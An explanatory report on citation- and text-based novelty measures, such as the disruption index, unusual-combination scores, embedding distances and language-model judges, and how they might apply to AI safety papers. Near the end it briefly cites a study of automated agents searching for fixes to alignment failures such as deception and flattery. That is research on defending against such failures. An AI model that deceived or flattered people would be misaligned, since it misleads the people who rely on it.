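Two kinds of score use citation data to estimate how new a paper is. The disruption index depends on what later authors cite alongside the paper, and unusual-combination scores depend on which earlier works the paper cites together. Citation counts measure attention, so they can't distinguish an overlooked new idea from a paper that deserved little attention.

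### The disruption index

Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced the disruption index in 2017 to study technological innovation, and other researchers later applied it to scientific papers. The formula is

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

- Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references.
- Nⱼ is the number that cite the work and at least one of its references.
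- Nₖ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the work itself.

A work's score is 1 if later papers cite it and none cites any of its references, and −1 if every later paper that cites either the work or its references cites both. Analysts often count only papers published in the first five years after the work.

Suppose that 10 later papers cite the invented Lyon paper but none of its references, 5 cite it together with at least one of its references, and 35 cite only its references (Nₖ). The score is (10 − 5)/50 = 0.1. If researchers in the field then started to write longer reference lists, more papers would cite something on Lyon's list. If Nₖ rose from 35 to 85, the score would halve to 5/100 = 0.05, even though the Lyon paper and the 15 papers that cite it had not changed.

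Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, argue that the index mainly shows whether a paper has displaced its most-cited reference, because that reference typically receives about 40 percent of the citations to all the paper's references. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on DNA, which replaced the rival model in its most-cited reference, scores 0.96. But the median paper's most-cited reference has 119 times as many citations as the paper itself, which pushes most scores towards zero. Even Nobel Prize-winning papers average only about 0.1.

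The index's scores do agree with experts' judgments of famous papers. Lin and colleagues report a survey in which 20 scholars named 190 papers as either disruptive or consolidating (extending earlier work). The disruptive papers averaged 0.21 on the index and the consolidating ones −0.011. In a random pair with one paper of each kind, the disruptive paper would score higher about 83 percent of the time. The survey provides little evidence about how the index performs on the ordinary papers that matter for crowding, because nobody nominates those.

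A low score also doesn't show that a paper is redundant. Later authors would probably cite Seoul's replication and Nairobi's larger model together with the Lyon paper, which would give both a negative score however useful they were. The Leeds paper repeated what several groups had already confirmed, but it could score well if it left those groups out of its references and later authors cited it without looking for earlier work. *Is science really running out of disruption* (2026), a blog post about a paper by Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors, lists such citation gaps as one of four sources of false disruption. The others are old ideas under new names, famous works that people cite for show, and reviews that later authors cite in place of the original studies.

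Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object that a paper can score 0.33 on the index with only three later papers citing it, if two do so without citing its references and the third also cites one of them. They also relabelled a published chart of countries and found Iraq and Nigeria at the top, with positive scores for 57.5 and 56 percent of their articles, compared with 27 percent for China. They suspect that the index reflects local citing habits, for example when authors replace internationally known references with national ones.

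### The dispute over declining disruption

The best-known result from the index is that science has become less disruptive. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported this in *Nature* in 2023, after analysing about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) summarises the result as a fall in average scores of around 90 percent between 1945 and 2010, to values near zero.

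Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced most of the fall to papers with no recorded references. For such a paper, Nⱼ and Nₖ are both zero, so the score is Nᵢ/Nᵢ = 1 once another paper cites it. The 2023 study's histograms omitted 972,161 papers with a score of 1 because of a bug in plotting software, but the analysis included them. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline for papers almost disappeared, and the decline for patents shrank substantially.

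They also sampled 100 papers with a disruption score of 1 and no recorded references from SciSciNet, an open database, and checked the originals. Ninety-three did have references. Missing references are more common in the records of older papers, so the early decades look more disruptive than they were.

A few papers can have this effect because nearly all the others score close to zero. The 2023 study used papers from Web of Science, a commercial database, and 4.3 percent of them had a score of 1, which alone adds 0.043 to the average. The original authors report an average score of 0.040, so if that figure covers the same papers, the other 95.7 percent must average slightly less than zero.

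*Nature* published the critique on August 12, 2026, with a reply from the original authors. In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, a public version of the reply, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) ran the critics' own statistical model, which adjusts for papers without references. On the Web of Science data, the predicted score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly as much as the gap between the scores of an average paper and a Nobel winner's paper. When they excluded every paper without references from the critics' preferred data, the average paper dropped by 15.5 percentile points over the same period.

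Park and colleagues also object to the critics' data. About a fifth of the SciSciNet records they could match to another database were not research. These included at least 2.8 million editorials, letters, obituaries and similar items, along with book reviews and 456 *For Dummies* guides. Most such items never had references. Their share of the sample fell from 40 percent in 1945 to 8 percent in 2010, so they could have produced much of the pattern that Holst and colleagues attribute to faulty records. Park and colleagues found 48 of the critics' 100 sampled papers in Web of Science, where 45 had their references properly recorded.

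Park and colleagues now accept that the histograms were wrong. Nobody disputes that a missing reference list forces a score of 1, or that SciSciNet lacks many reference lists and includes many items that don't belong in a study of research papers. The critics, for their part, no longer attribute the whole decline to bad records. Their 2024 title called the artefacts "the hidden drivers" of the decline, but their title in *Nature* says only that artefacts "can partially drive" it. They also don't claim that science is becoming more groundbreaking, according to VUB, the Brussels university where most of them work.

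The size of any real decline is still uncertain. With over 20 million papers, even a trivial change would be statistically significant, so the significance tests that Park and colleagues stress are little help in judging its size. Percentile points can exaggerate the decline, because a tiny change in score moves a paper past many others when most scores are bunched near zero. The fall of 0.082 is harder to dismiss, but it and the critics' flat curve could both be correct, because they were calculated differently. The fall comes from a model that adjusts for several other features of papers, such as the length of their reference lists, while the flat curve is a plain average that leaves out the papers that scored 1.

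The check of 48 papers doesn't settle the matter either. It sampled only papers whose references SciSciNet had lost, so it shows that Web of Science is better at keeping those references, but not how often Web of Science loses others. Park and colleagues report that Web of Science had lost the references in 1.2 percent of cases where SciSciNet had them. Even that rate could matter, because only 4.3 percent of papers had a score of 1 to begin with.

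Outsiders can't easily check, because Web of Science is not open. The critics say they reconstructed the 2023 data, but Funk told The Economist that they did it improperly. Curry (*Meta Morsels 3*, October 2026) described the dispute as not yet fully resolved and quoted Funk as saying that citation measures are "kind of far from the thing that we really want to measure".

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 105 other studies, and the large majority report a decline, as the 2023 paper did. The 2023 paper's three authors also co-wrote this inventory, and many of the studies use the same few databases, so they may share those databases' faults. But faulty records of references can't explain the declines found in studies of product features or the text of patents, which don't use citations.

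One of the 105 studies, which covers 41 million papers, found that the share with a positive score fell from nearly 50 percent in 1965 to under 20 percent in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about level. If the index measured value, that steady number would be stronger evidence for crowding than a falling average, because it would mean that decades of extra papers brought no additional breakthroughs. But growth in the literature also makes a high score harder to reach.

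### Citation inflation

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, make an objection that would apply even if every record were complete. They rewrite the index as

D = [(Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ)] × 1/(1 + R), where R = Nₖ / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ)

The part in square brackets always lies between −1 and 1, but R has no upper limit and grows as reference lists get longer. For the Lyon paper, the bracket stays at 5/15 = 0.33 while R rises from 2.3 to 5.7, which lowers the score from 0.1 to 0.05. The average *Nature* article had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020, so the effect over several decades could be large.

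Longer reference lists can also change the sign of the score. If 3 of the 10 papers that cited Lyon alone added one reference from Lyon's list, the counts would be 7, 8 and 85. The score would fall to −0.01, and the Lyon paper would move from disruptive to consolidating even though no one relied on it any more or less.

Petersen and colleagues tested the idea on real papers from a journal that published research articles in two formats between 2011 and 2015. The formats were nearly identical except that one allowed longer articles, which had longer reference lists. The comparison supported their argument and is good evidence, though authors who need more pages may also be doing somewhat different work. The team then analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, adjusting for reference lists and other factors. The trend over time was barely distinguishable from noise, with a slight rise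 in disruption after 2005.

Wu and colleagues answer that the sample starts after the steepest part of the decline and leaves out papers with fewer than 10 references or more than 1,000 citations, which may include the disruptive ones. These are reasonable objections about the trend, but they don't affect the arithmetic, which anyone comparing scores from different years has to account for.

Park and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by dropping Nₖ from the formula. They compared real citations with a shuffled version in which each paper keeps its numbers of references and citations but the links are random. Scores declined in the real network but stayed flat in the shuffled one. The flat result is less informative than it looks, because hardly any paper in a shuffled network cites both a work and one of its references. Nⱼ is therefore almost zero, and the score is about 1 in every year,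 however long the reference lists are.

### Unusual combinations of cited journals

The second kind of score uses a paper's own reference list, so it is available when the paper appears. Brian Uzzi and three colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2013. They assumed that a new idea often combines knowledge that people rarely use together, and they treated the journals a paper cited as a sign of what knowledge it combined. According to *International Research Collaboration* (2018), they used nearly 18 million articles with 302 million references to 15,613 journals.

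For every pair of journals, they counted how often papers cited both, then shuffled the citations to see how often this would happen by chance. The difference gives the pair a z-score:

z = (observed count − average count after shuffling) / standard deviation after shuffling

If papers cite a robotics journal and a law journal together 40 times, and shuffling the citations gives an average of 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the pair has a z-score of −3, which is unusual. A paper with 30 references to different journals contains 435 pairs. To get one number per paper, analysts often take the z-score at the 10th percentile of its pairs and reverse the sign, as *Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition* (2025) does. Using the 10th percentile captures the paper's more unusual pairs but keeps a single odd reference from determining the score.

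Uzzi and colleagues found that the highest-impact papers relied mostly on ordinary combinations. Papers that added a few unusual pairs to a conventional base were twice as likely as others to become highly cited. A paper that looks mostly conventional may therefore be a good one. *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018) describes a later check in which *Nature*, *Science* and one other general journal accounted for 9.4 percent of all unusual pairs. These journals publish on every subject, so a pair that includes one of them may look unusual even when the cited articles cover the same topic.

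Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, used a stricter test that counted only pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. They gave more weight to pairs whose journals had little in common. By this test, 11 percent of papers were novel. A highly novel paper had 40 percent higher odds of becoming one of the most-cited 1 percent in its field and year than a comparable paper with no new pairs.

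According to the researchers' summary on VoxEU, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the top-cited when citations were counted over less than three years, but more likely from the fourth year on. Moderately novel papers had a clear advantage only after nine years. The extra citations came from other fields, and the papers tended to appear in less prestigious journals. A citation count taken two years after publication would therefore tend to make some of the most original work look the least useful.

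This result depends on a score whose validity is doubtful. *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references* (2019) compared both scores with how biomedical experts had tagged papers, for example as new findings. The score based on Uzzi's method mostly matched the experts' tags. The one from Wang and colleagues matched only some of them, and the study casts doubt on its use. Late recognition may still be real, but Wang and colleagues showed it for papers with new journal pairs, and some of those papers may contain no new idea.

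### Scoring safety papers

No published study appears to report a disruption index or an unusual-combination score for AI safety research. The nearest evidence covers AI as a whole. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) computed the disruption index for AI papers to compare universities with companies. The inventory by Wu and colleagues includes a study in which AI research became more disruptive after 2014. Deep learning displaced older methods during those years, so the increase is weak evidence of whether a given safety question is crowded today.

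The most obvious obstacle to scoring safety papers is that most are too recent. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the three-conference tracker, 1,743 are from 2025 or 2026. Only 66 are from 2021 or earlier and will have a full five-year citation record at the end of 2026. A three-year window would raise that number to 215, but in the data from Wang and colleagues, highly novel papers were only beginning to catch up in citations after about three years. A short window would do less harm if machine-learning papers collect citations faster than the articles in that study. They may, but an analyst would have to show this first.

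The choice of citation window can even reverse a result. Lin and colleagues describe a dispute over whether small teams produce more disruptive work than large ones. Large teams score higher on disruption with five years of citations, after adjusting for other factors, but small teams score higher with more than ten years. Hardly any papers in the tracker's safety class are old enough for the longer window.

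Safety papers also cite many sources that databases handle badly. A preprint may enter a database with only part of its reference list or none of it, and posts on the Alignment Forum or reports on a company's website may have no record at all. Social scientists have a similar problem, because some databases don't index books, which inflates their disruption scores. The table shows how such gaps would change the Lyon paper's score. In the second row, the missing post was the only reference that Lyon shared with 2 of the 5 papers in Nⱼ and 20 of the 35 in Nₖ. In the last row, Lyon's reference list includes an additional, popular paper. It is also cited by 2,000 unrelated papers and by 4 of the 10 papers that previously cited Lyon but none of its references.

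| Lyon's reference list in the database | Nᵢ | Nⱼ | Nₖ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10 | 5 | 35 | 0.10 |
| Without one influential forum post | 12 | 3 | 15 | 0.30 |
| Empty | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Complete, with a fashionable reference added | 6 | 9 | 2,035 | −0.001 |

These gaps could create a false decline like the one Holst and colleagues describe. The share of the tracker's papers connected to specialist safety organisations has fallen sharply since 2019. If those papers cite more forum posts, early safety papers would lose more of their references and look more disruptive. The average score would then fall as outsiders joined, even if the research were no less original.

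A fashionable reference, by contrast, pushes a score to almost exactly zero. Authors often cite the report on a popular model because they ran their tests on that model, or a famous safety paper because reviewers expect to see it. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) notes more generally that the index infers intellectual relationships from citations, so each citation that doesn't reflect one adds noise. Researchers have proposed variants to reduce this noise, including DI₅, which counts a later paper in Nⱼ only if it shares at least five references with the work being scored. Reviewing the research in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics* (2023), Leibel and Bornmann found that DI₅ agrees better with other evidence than the original index does, but they consider none of the variants ready for evaluating research.

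Unusual-combination scores can be computed without waiting for a paper to be cited, but they use journals as a guide to content, and journals are a poor guide in this field. Many references in a safety paper are to preprints or to papers from a few large machine-learning conferences. If the database treats the preprint server as one journal, the score doesn't count it as a combination when an interpretability paper cites one preprint on neuroscience and another on cryptography. A paper that cites an obscure law review for one definition, however, might score as highly original.

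The free software package *Novelpy* (2022) calculates both kinds of score, so most of the work would go into preparing the data. An analyst would have to extract reference lists from the papers, give forum posts and company reports their own entries, and merge the preprint and conference versions of each paper. Papers whose reference lists are still empty would need checking by hand. Papers with fewer than about ten citations are best left out, because one more citation could change their scores too much. To score unusual combinations, the analyst could use narrower topics instead of journals.

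Each safety paper also needs a comparison group of other machine-learning papers from the same months with reference lists of similar length. Citation inflation would affect both groups, so a decline among safety papers alone would be more informative than any average. The analyst should repeat the calculation with several windows and variants. Safety researchers who haven't seen the scores could label a sample of papers as redundant, useful extensions or new departures, to test whether low scores go with redundancy. The 370 safety papers from 2024, the first large group in the tracker, will not have five full years of citations until the end of 2029.

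## Novelty scores computed from text

Analysts can compute a novelty score from the text of a conference paper or forum post on the day it appears. This suits safety research, where most papers are recent and databases often lack their references. But according to *A review on the novelty measurements of academic papers* (2025), peer review is still the only generally accepted way to judge novelty across disciplines. Automatic methods measure distances between embeddings, compare individual claims, or prompt a language model to rate novelty.

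### What each method compares

Suppose a team in Quito follows up the invented Lyon experiment and posts this abstract:

> After we train a chat model on harmless cooking questions, it refuses fewer dangerous requests. The drop is smaller in larger models, and a single direction in the model's internal activity accounts for it. Mixing ten examples of refusals into the training data prevents the drop.

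The Lyon paper already reported the first finding and the Nairobi paper the second. The other two are new.

To calculate an embedding score, a program compares the embedding of the paper's title and abstract with those of the papers in the reference pool. The usual distance between two embeddings, a and b, is

d = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and |a| is the length of a as an arrow in space. The distance is 0 if the two arrows point the same way and grows as they diverge. If the five closest earlier papers lie at distances of 0.10 (Lyon), 0.14 (Nairobi), 0.21, 0.25 and 0.30, the simplest score for the Quito paper is the distance to its nearest neighbour, 0.10.

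Other scores measure local density, which is how crowded the paper's surroundings are. One such score is the average distance to the five neighbours, which is 0.20. *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025) also describes counting the papers within a given radius.

These numbers mean little on their own because some fields are more densely packed than others, so 0.20 could be remarkable in one field and ordinary in another. *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* (2025) warns that this variation makes density scores much less accurate for ideas from mixed fields, and proposes a relative score. To compute it, the program calculates the same average for each of the Quito paper's neighbours and counts how many have a smaller average than the Quito paper. If 30 out of 100 do, the Quito paper scores 30.

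For a claim-based score, a language model splits the abstract into its four claims. For each one, it finds the most similar claims in earlier papers and decides whether any of them already implies it. Two of the four claims are new, so the score is 0.5. Suppose an earlier paper, mainly about flattery, had already mentioned the direction, and another on medical chatbots had already used the remedy. The claim score would drop to zero, but the embedding scores would hardly change, because neither paper resembles the Quito abstract as a whole.

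To produce a verdict, a language model takes an abstract, sometimes with related papers, and classifies the idea as novel or not, rates its novelty on a scale, or picks the more novel of two ideas. It is hard to tell what the model compares the abstract with, because the verdict also depends on what the model learned in training. Claude's novelty scores for the safety papers in the newcomer's database are verdicts of this kind.

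### Three requirements for any score

Nobody has a list of papers with their true novelty, so there is no direct way to check a score. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, leave the paper unchanged and alter its reference pool instead. They require three things of any novelty score:

- Redundancy: the score must fall as the pool covers more of the paper's content.
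- Relevance: the score must rise as the pool becomes less relevant to the paper.
- Temporality: the score must fall as the pool moves later in time, because later papers are more likely to contain the same ideas.

Liu and Zhai acknowledge that a score could meet all three and still measure novelty poorly, but one that fails them is not measuring novelty properly.

The sample contained 100 papers from each of ten AI research topics, such as code generation and drug discovery. Each set of 100 came from a collection of between one and two thousand papers on that topic. None of the topics was AI safety as such, though one was hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods.

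Four of the ten systems tested use embeddings. One takes the distance to the nearest earlier paper, and another is the relative density score. SemNovel measures distances after flattening the embeddings onto a two-dimensional map, and FastTextLOF looks for outliers among titles. Two more systems, NovaScore and OpenNovelty, compare claims. Three rely on a language model's judgment: the novelty check from the AI Scientist (a program that automates research), RAG-Novelty, which rates papers from 1 to 10, and a tournament in which the model chooses between pairs of papers. The last system, from the program AutoResearchClaw, mostly counts shared keywords.

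To test redundancy, Liu and Zhai added either an exact copy or a thorough paraphrase of the paper to the pool. They also had a language model extract about seven claims from each paper and reword them, then added each reworded claim to the abstract of a different earlier paper on a similar subject. The table shows how often the score moved in the right direction for the eight systems that produce a score. Liu and Zhai counted an unchanged score as a failure.

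| System | Exact copy added | Paraphrase added | A quarter of the claims added, spread out | Pool swapped for a distant field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest earlier paper | 100% | 99% | 66% | 100% |
| Relative density | 99% | 97% | 53% | 99% |
| SemNovel | 43% | 40% | 51% | 5% |
| FastTextLOF | 52% | 50% | not tested | 65% |
| NovaScore | 73% | 49% | 43% | 46% |
| AI Scientist check | 70% | 73% | 50% | 89% |
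| RAG-Novelty | 28% | 26% | 24% | 29% |
| AutoResearchClaw check | 100% | 60% | 2% | 3% |

The two best embedding scores caught nearly every copy and paraphrase. But the paraphrases could keep technical names, so this test doesn't cover methods that a team reinvents under a new name.

Most of the systems failed when Liu and Zhai spread the claims over several papers. Even after they had planted every claim, the average distance to the nearest earlier paper fell only from 0.230 to 0.206, so a paper with no new claims kept about 90 percent of its original score. NovaScore compares claims directly and should have done much better, but its average fell only from 0.64 to 0.59.

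OpenNovelty came closer to what an analyst would want. Its written assessments name the earlier work, so Liu and Zhai checked whether it named the papers they had altered. It named them for all the exact copies, at least 96 percent of the paraphrases, and 76 to 78 percent of the papers whose claims were spread out, with no false alarms on 99 unaltered pools. The test covered only 100 papers on two topics because OpenNovelty processes about half a million tokens (pieces of words) per paper. Assessing the 2,328 safety papers in the three-conference tracker would take more than a billion tokens.

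Some of the failures in the table have technical causes. SemNovel redraws its map for each pool. When Liu and Zhai kept the map fixed, SemNovel passed the distant-field test 99 to 100 percent of the time. RAG-Novelty usually gave the same rating whatever the pool contained. In the tournament, a paper's rank fell about as often when Liu and Zhai added an unrelated paper as when they added a copy.

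The most realistic relevance test was also harder. It removed the works that a paper cites, which should make the paper look more novel, but the distance to the nearest paper rose for only 59 percent of papers and the relative density score rose for 79 percent.

All the systems did poorly on the last temporality test, which compared each paper with work published soon after it. A paper should score lower in this comparison because later authors should have absorbed some of its ideas, but no system reliably lowered the score. The nearest later paper was on average slightly further away (0.259) than the nearest of the most recent earlier papers (0.252). Liu and Zhai suspect that the scores partly reflect when a text was written. Safety researchers change their vocabulary quickly (the phrase "emergent misalignment", for example, dates only from 2025), so a paper that restates an older finding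 in current terms may look more novel than it is.

### Cases where a reviewer disputed novelty

Liu and Zhai also looked for real redundancy, using the reviews of 8,294 papers from ICLR 2022 and 2023. They used a language model to help find passages where a reviewer disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier work, and identified 563 pairs of disputed and earlier papers. In 353 of these pairs, the disputed paper did not cite the earlier one, so following citations would not have revealed the overlap.

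For 197 of the pairs, they had already collected the earlier work. They scored each disputed paper with and without that work in the pool. Adding it should lower the paper's novelty score.

| Score | Fell | Did not change | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest earlier paper | 50 (25%) | 147 | 0 |
| Relative density | 67 (34%) | 126 | 4 |
| NovaScore | 47 (24%) | 103 | 47 |

NovaScore rose as often as it fell, so its 24 percent figure is noise. The first score failed because it can change only if the named work becomes the nearest neighbour, and that work typically ranked eighth. Liu and Zhai estimate that a score using the 20 nearest papers would change in over half of the cases.

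A language model checked 50 of the pairs and judged that 86 percent were real disputes linked to the correct earlier work. An error rate of 14 percent can't explain why the scores didn't fall in 66 to 76 percent of the pairs. Reviewers can also be mistaken about novelty, but they tended to name well-known work, which should be easier to match than an obscure forum post.

Researchers often validate a novelty score by comparing it with reviewers' ratings. In 2022 and 2023, ICLR asked reviewers to rate the technical and empirical novelty of each paper. For each kind of novelty, Liu and Zhai selected the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers on which reviewers closely agreed. Of the 100 papers rated highest for technical novelty, 88 were accepted, compared with one of the 100 rated lowest. The ratings therefore hardly distinguish novelty from overall quality, at least at the extremes.

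Seven of the eight systems had correlations between −0.20 and 0.18 with these ratings. The eighth, RAG-Novelty, reached 0.69 for technical novelty, although it had failed to detect exact copies. When Liu and Zhai replaced its information about each paper's related work with the information for a random other paper, the correlation stayed at 0.68. RAG-Novelty was evidently scoring how good the abstract seemed, without comparing it with earlier work.

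Liu and Zhai also report that the correlation disappeared among accepted papers. This is weaker evidence because 88 of the 89 accepted papers in that sample came from the high-novelty group, which left little variation to explain.

### Language models as judges

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, used peer reviews to label ICLR 2026 submissions as novel or less novel. A language model extracted passages that praised or disputed a submission's originality, and a human annotator agreed with its reading in 47 of 50 cases. A paper was labelled novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the paper was accepted with an average rating in the top tenth of its research area. The less novel papers met the opposite conditions. This left 154 novel papers and 145 less novel ones.

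These labels are more specific than an acceptance decision, but the rating requirement makes them depend on overall quality too. A language model that detected only quality would still score well.

The study tested six models as judges, all trained before the submission deadline. In one experiment, each judge read one abstract at a time and decided whether the idea was novel. The table shows how well the judges did on human-written papers with and without a definition of novelty in their instructions. The score averages accuracy across the two groups, so 100 is perfect and guessing gives about 50.

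| Judge | With a definition | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.2 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.4 | 58.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7 | 71.0 |

Removing the definition helped two of the Claude models and hurt two of the GPT models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from last place to fourth.

Judges that chose between two ideas could be even less stable. In one set of 154 pairs, Sternlicht and colleagues matched each novel paper with an idea that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had generated given only the name of the research area. One prompt told the judge that reviewers at a top conference had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another asked which idea was novel, without mentioning reviewers. Switching from the first prompt to the second lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage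 points and changed its verdict on 55.8 percent of the pairs.

Those changes reveal errors whether or not the labels are right, because two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be correct. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the changes, since each verdict combined six answers, three for each order of the two ideas.

The same change had a smaller effect when both ideas came from human-written papers, which is the relevant case for a bibliometric study. It lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by about 7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 21. A 21-point shift could still change a conclusion about whether a field is becoming less original.

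Giving the judges related papers to read helped less than one might expect. In one case, a judge first called a combination of two concepts novel, as the reviewers had. After reading papers that presented each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients. A judge could dismiss the Quito abstract in the same way if its four findings had all appeared separately. Liu and Zhai want a score to fall in such cases, but they also accept that assembling known claims into a coherent whole is a contribution, so how far the score should fall is a matter of judgment.

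Newer models may be more consistent, though a newer GPT model with unlimited web search did no better than the best of the six. An analyst who uses a language model to score safety papers should therefore choose several reasonable prompts in advance and report how many verdicts change between them. Having the model list each paper's claims and name the earlier work that contains them would also help, because readers could then check its verdicts. Even a reliable verdict on novelty would not show whether a safety proposal is any good, which is harder to judge.

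### Why novelty falls as the pool grows

A growing field presents a different problem for embedding scores, because growth alone brings the nearest papers closer. If papers vary in D independent ways and are spread fairly evenly, the straight-line distance to the nearest of n earlier papers shrinks roughly in proportion to

n^(−1/D)

The tracker contains 114 safety papers from before 2023 and 1,329 from before 2026. If D were 10, which is only an assumption, this growth would reduce the typical straight-line distance by about 22 percent. The distance d defined earlier is roughly proportional to the square of the straight-line distance when papers are close together, so it would fall by about 39 percent. The average novelty score by year would therefore decline steeply even if researchers did not change how they work.

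Pool size distorted one of Liu and Zhai's own tests. Their relative density score should be lower when a paper is compared with later papers than with earlier ones. This held for 57 percent of papers when they used the full earlier pool, but for only 28 percent when they used a random sample of it the same size as the later set.

The standard remedy is to compare every paper with the same number of earlier papers. For safety research, an analyst could draw 114 earlier papers at random for each new one and average the score over many such draws. *More of the same?* (2026), a study of rising similarity between scientific papers, uses a fixed-size pool for its main results. It also checks AI preprints using a pool that grew over time, but treats that result only as a sign of the trend's direction.

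Another solution is to compare papers only with others from the same year. Safari and Babaei (2026), in *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT*, rescaled their scores so that every year had the same average and spread. They found that articles from institutions in countries where English is not the dominant language became less novel relative to the rest after 2022, by 0.176 standard deviations. But the rescaling removes any general rise or fall in novelty, so the scores can't show whether a whole field is becoming more repetitive.

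*A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026), which studies collections of medical images, uses a third method. It compares the novelty of each year's images with the novelty of an equally large random sample of older images, measuring both against the same pool. The same method would also work for papers.

A fixed-size pool shows whether papers are becoming more alike, but it is poor at finding duplicates. If a 2026 paper repeats a single earlier one, a random draw of 114 out of 1,329 papers has only a 9 percent chance of including it, so finding such cases requires the full pool. As with counts of matching pairs, a drop in novelty scores caused by a growing literature can also reflect a real loss of novelty, if the larger literature already contains what the new paper says.

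Novelty scores depend on which papers are in the comparison pool, as well as how many. A pool of only safety papers would make techniques reinvented from language processing look original. Safari and Babaei point out that embeddings can't fully separate an idea from its wording. The embeddings of abstracts could therefore move closer together just because more authors use the same writing tools.

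### Measuring the breadth of a whole literature

Embeddings can also show how wide a range of topics a group of papers covers. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* for 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model classified 310,957 of them, or 0.75 percent, as using AI methods, based on their titles and abstracts.

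They then drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others from the same field and converted each paper into an embedding, p. If c is the average of all the embeddings in a sample, the breadth of the sample is

KE = the largest value of |pᵢ − c|

which is the distance from the centre to the most remote paper. Hao and colleagues call this "knowledge extent". Larger samples are more likely to include a remote paper, so they used samples of equal size and repeated the draw 1,000 times.

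The median breadth was 4.63 percent smaller for the papers that used AI. Their breadth was also smaller in all six fields, and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. The 4.63 percent is a difference in distance, not in the number of topics covered. Breadth depends on the single most remote paper in each sample, which could be an outlier, but the papers that used AI were also more concentrated on a second measure that uses the whole distribution.

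The design can show that papers using AI are more alike than papers that don't, but not that AI caused scientists to narrow their interests. AI methods need data, and Hao and colleagues found that data availability seemed to explain much of where scientists used them. The scientists who adopted AI may have been the ones already working on data-rich questions. Shared technical language could also make the embeddings more similar, because papers on proteins and on earthquakes may both describe training a neural network. Hao and colleagues concede that they can't fully identify the causal link.

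The comparison also doesn't show that science as a whole has become narrower. AI papers were a tiny part of the total, and adding a narrow group of papers to a broad literature doesn't make the literature less broad.

Hao and colleagues also report evidence of overlapping work, based on 590 million pairs of papers that cite the same earlier paper. The closest pairs in which neither paper cites the other were 76.5 percent closer together than the closest pairs in which one does. This could mean that teams duplicated each other's work without knowing it. But there were about ten times as many pairs without a citation, and the smallest distance in a larger group tends to be smaller by chance, for the same reason that a growing pool of papers lowers novelty scores.

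The study leaves out computer science and mathematics, so its results don't cover AI safety research. But its method would be easy to apply to that field. An analyst could take 100 safety papers from each year since 2023, compute their breadth, and compare the trend with that of other machine-learning papers.

The closest measurement from safety research concerns AI agents rather than published papers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of agents search for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. They sorted the agents' proposals into families of methods and measured how evenly the proposals were spread across them. The spread stayed roughly level, declining slightly, while the best results kept improving. Broader exploration was not associated with better results,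 but the agents were working towards fixed benchmarks, where variety may matter less than in a field where researchers still have to decide which questions to ask.

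## The share of papers that restate known findings

Breadth and average novelty don't show what share of papers restate known findings, because a literature can narrow without any paper repeating another. Without a direct measurement of that share for safety research, the nearest evidence comes from a search for similar passages in the full text of papers from eight sciences, and from medicine, where researchers can calculate when earlier trials had already answered a question.

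### Passages that resemble earlier work

*More of the same?*, by the mathematicians Ilan Doron-Arad and Elchanan Mossel, covers astrophysics, bioinformatics, chemistry, climate change, machine learning, medicine, psychology and quantum computing. For each field and year from 2015 to 2025, they took the first 300 suitable papers from a search of CORE, a large open-access collection. They compared each of these 26,400 papers with a reference pool of 3,000 papers in the same field from the preceding five years.

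A program cut the papers into overlapping passages of 160 words and converted each passage into an embedding. Two passages matched if they shared at least six distinctive terms and their embeddings were very close (a distance of at most 0.16). The program discarded pairs that shared an author or five consecutive words, so the remaining matches are closer to paraphrases than to copied text.

Matched passages made up an average of 0.43 percent of a paper's text from 2015 to 2020 and 1.34 percent by 2025. In a 6,000-word paper, that is a rise from about 26 words to about 80. The increase came mainly from more papers having a match, not from longer matches. In 2025, 25.2 percent of papers had at least one match, and matched text made up about 5 percent of those papers on average (1.34 divided by 0.252).

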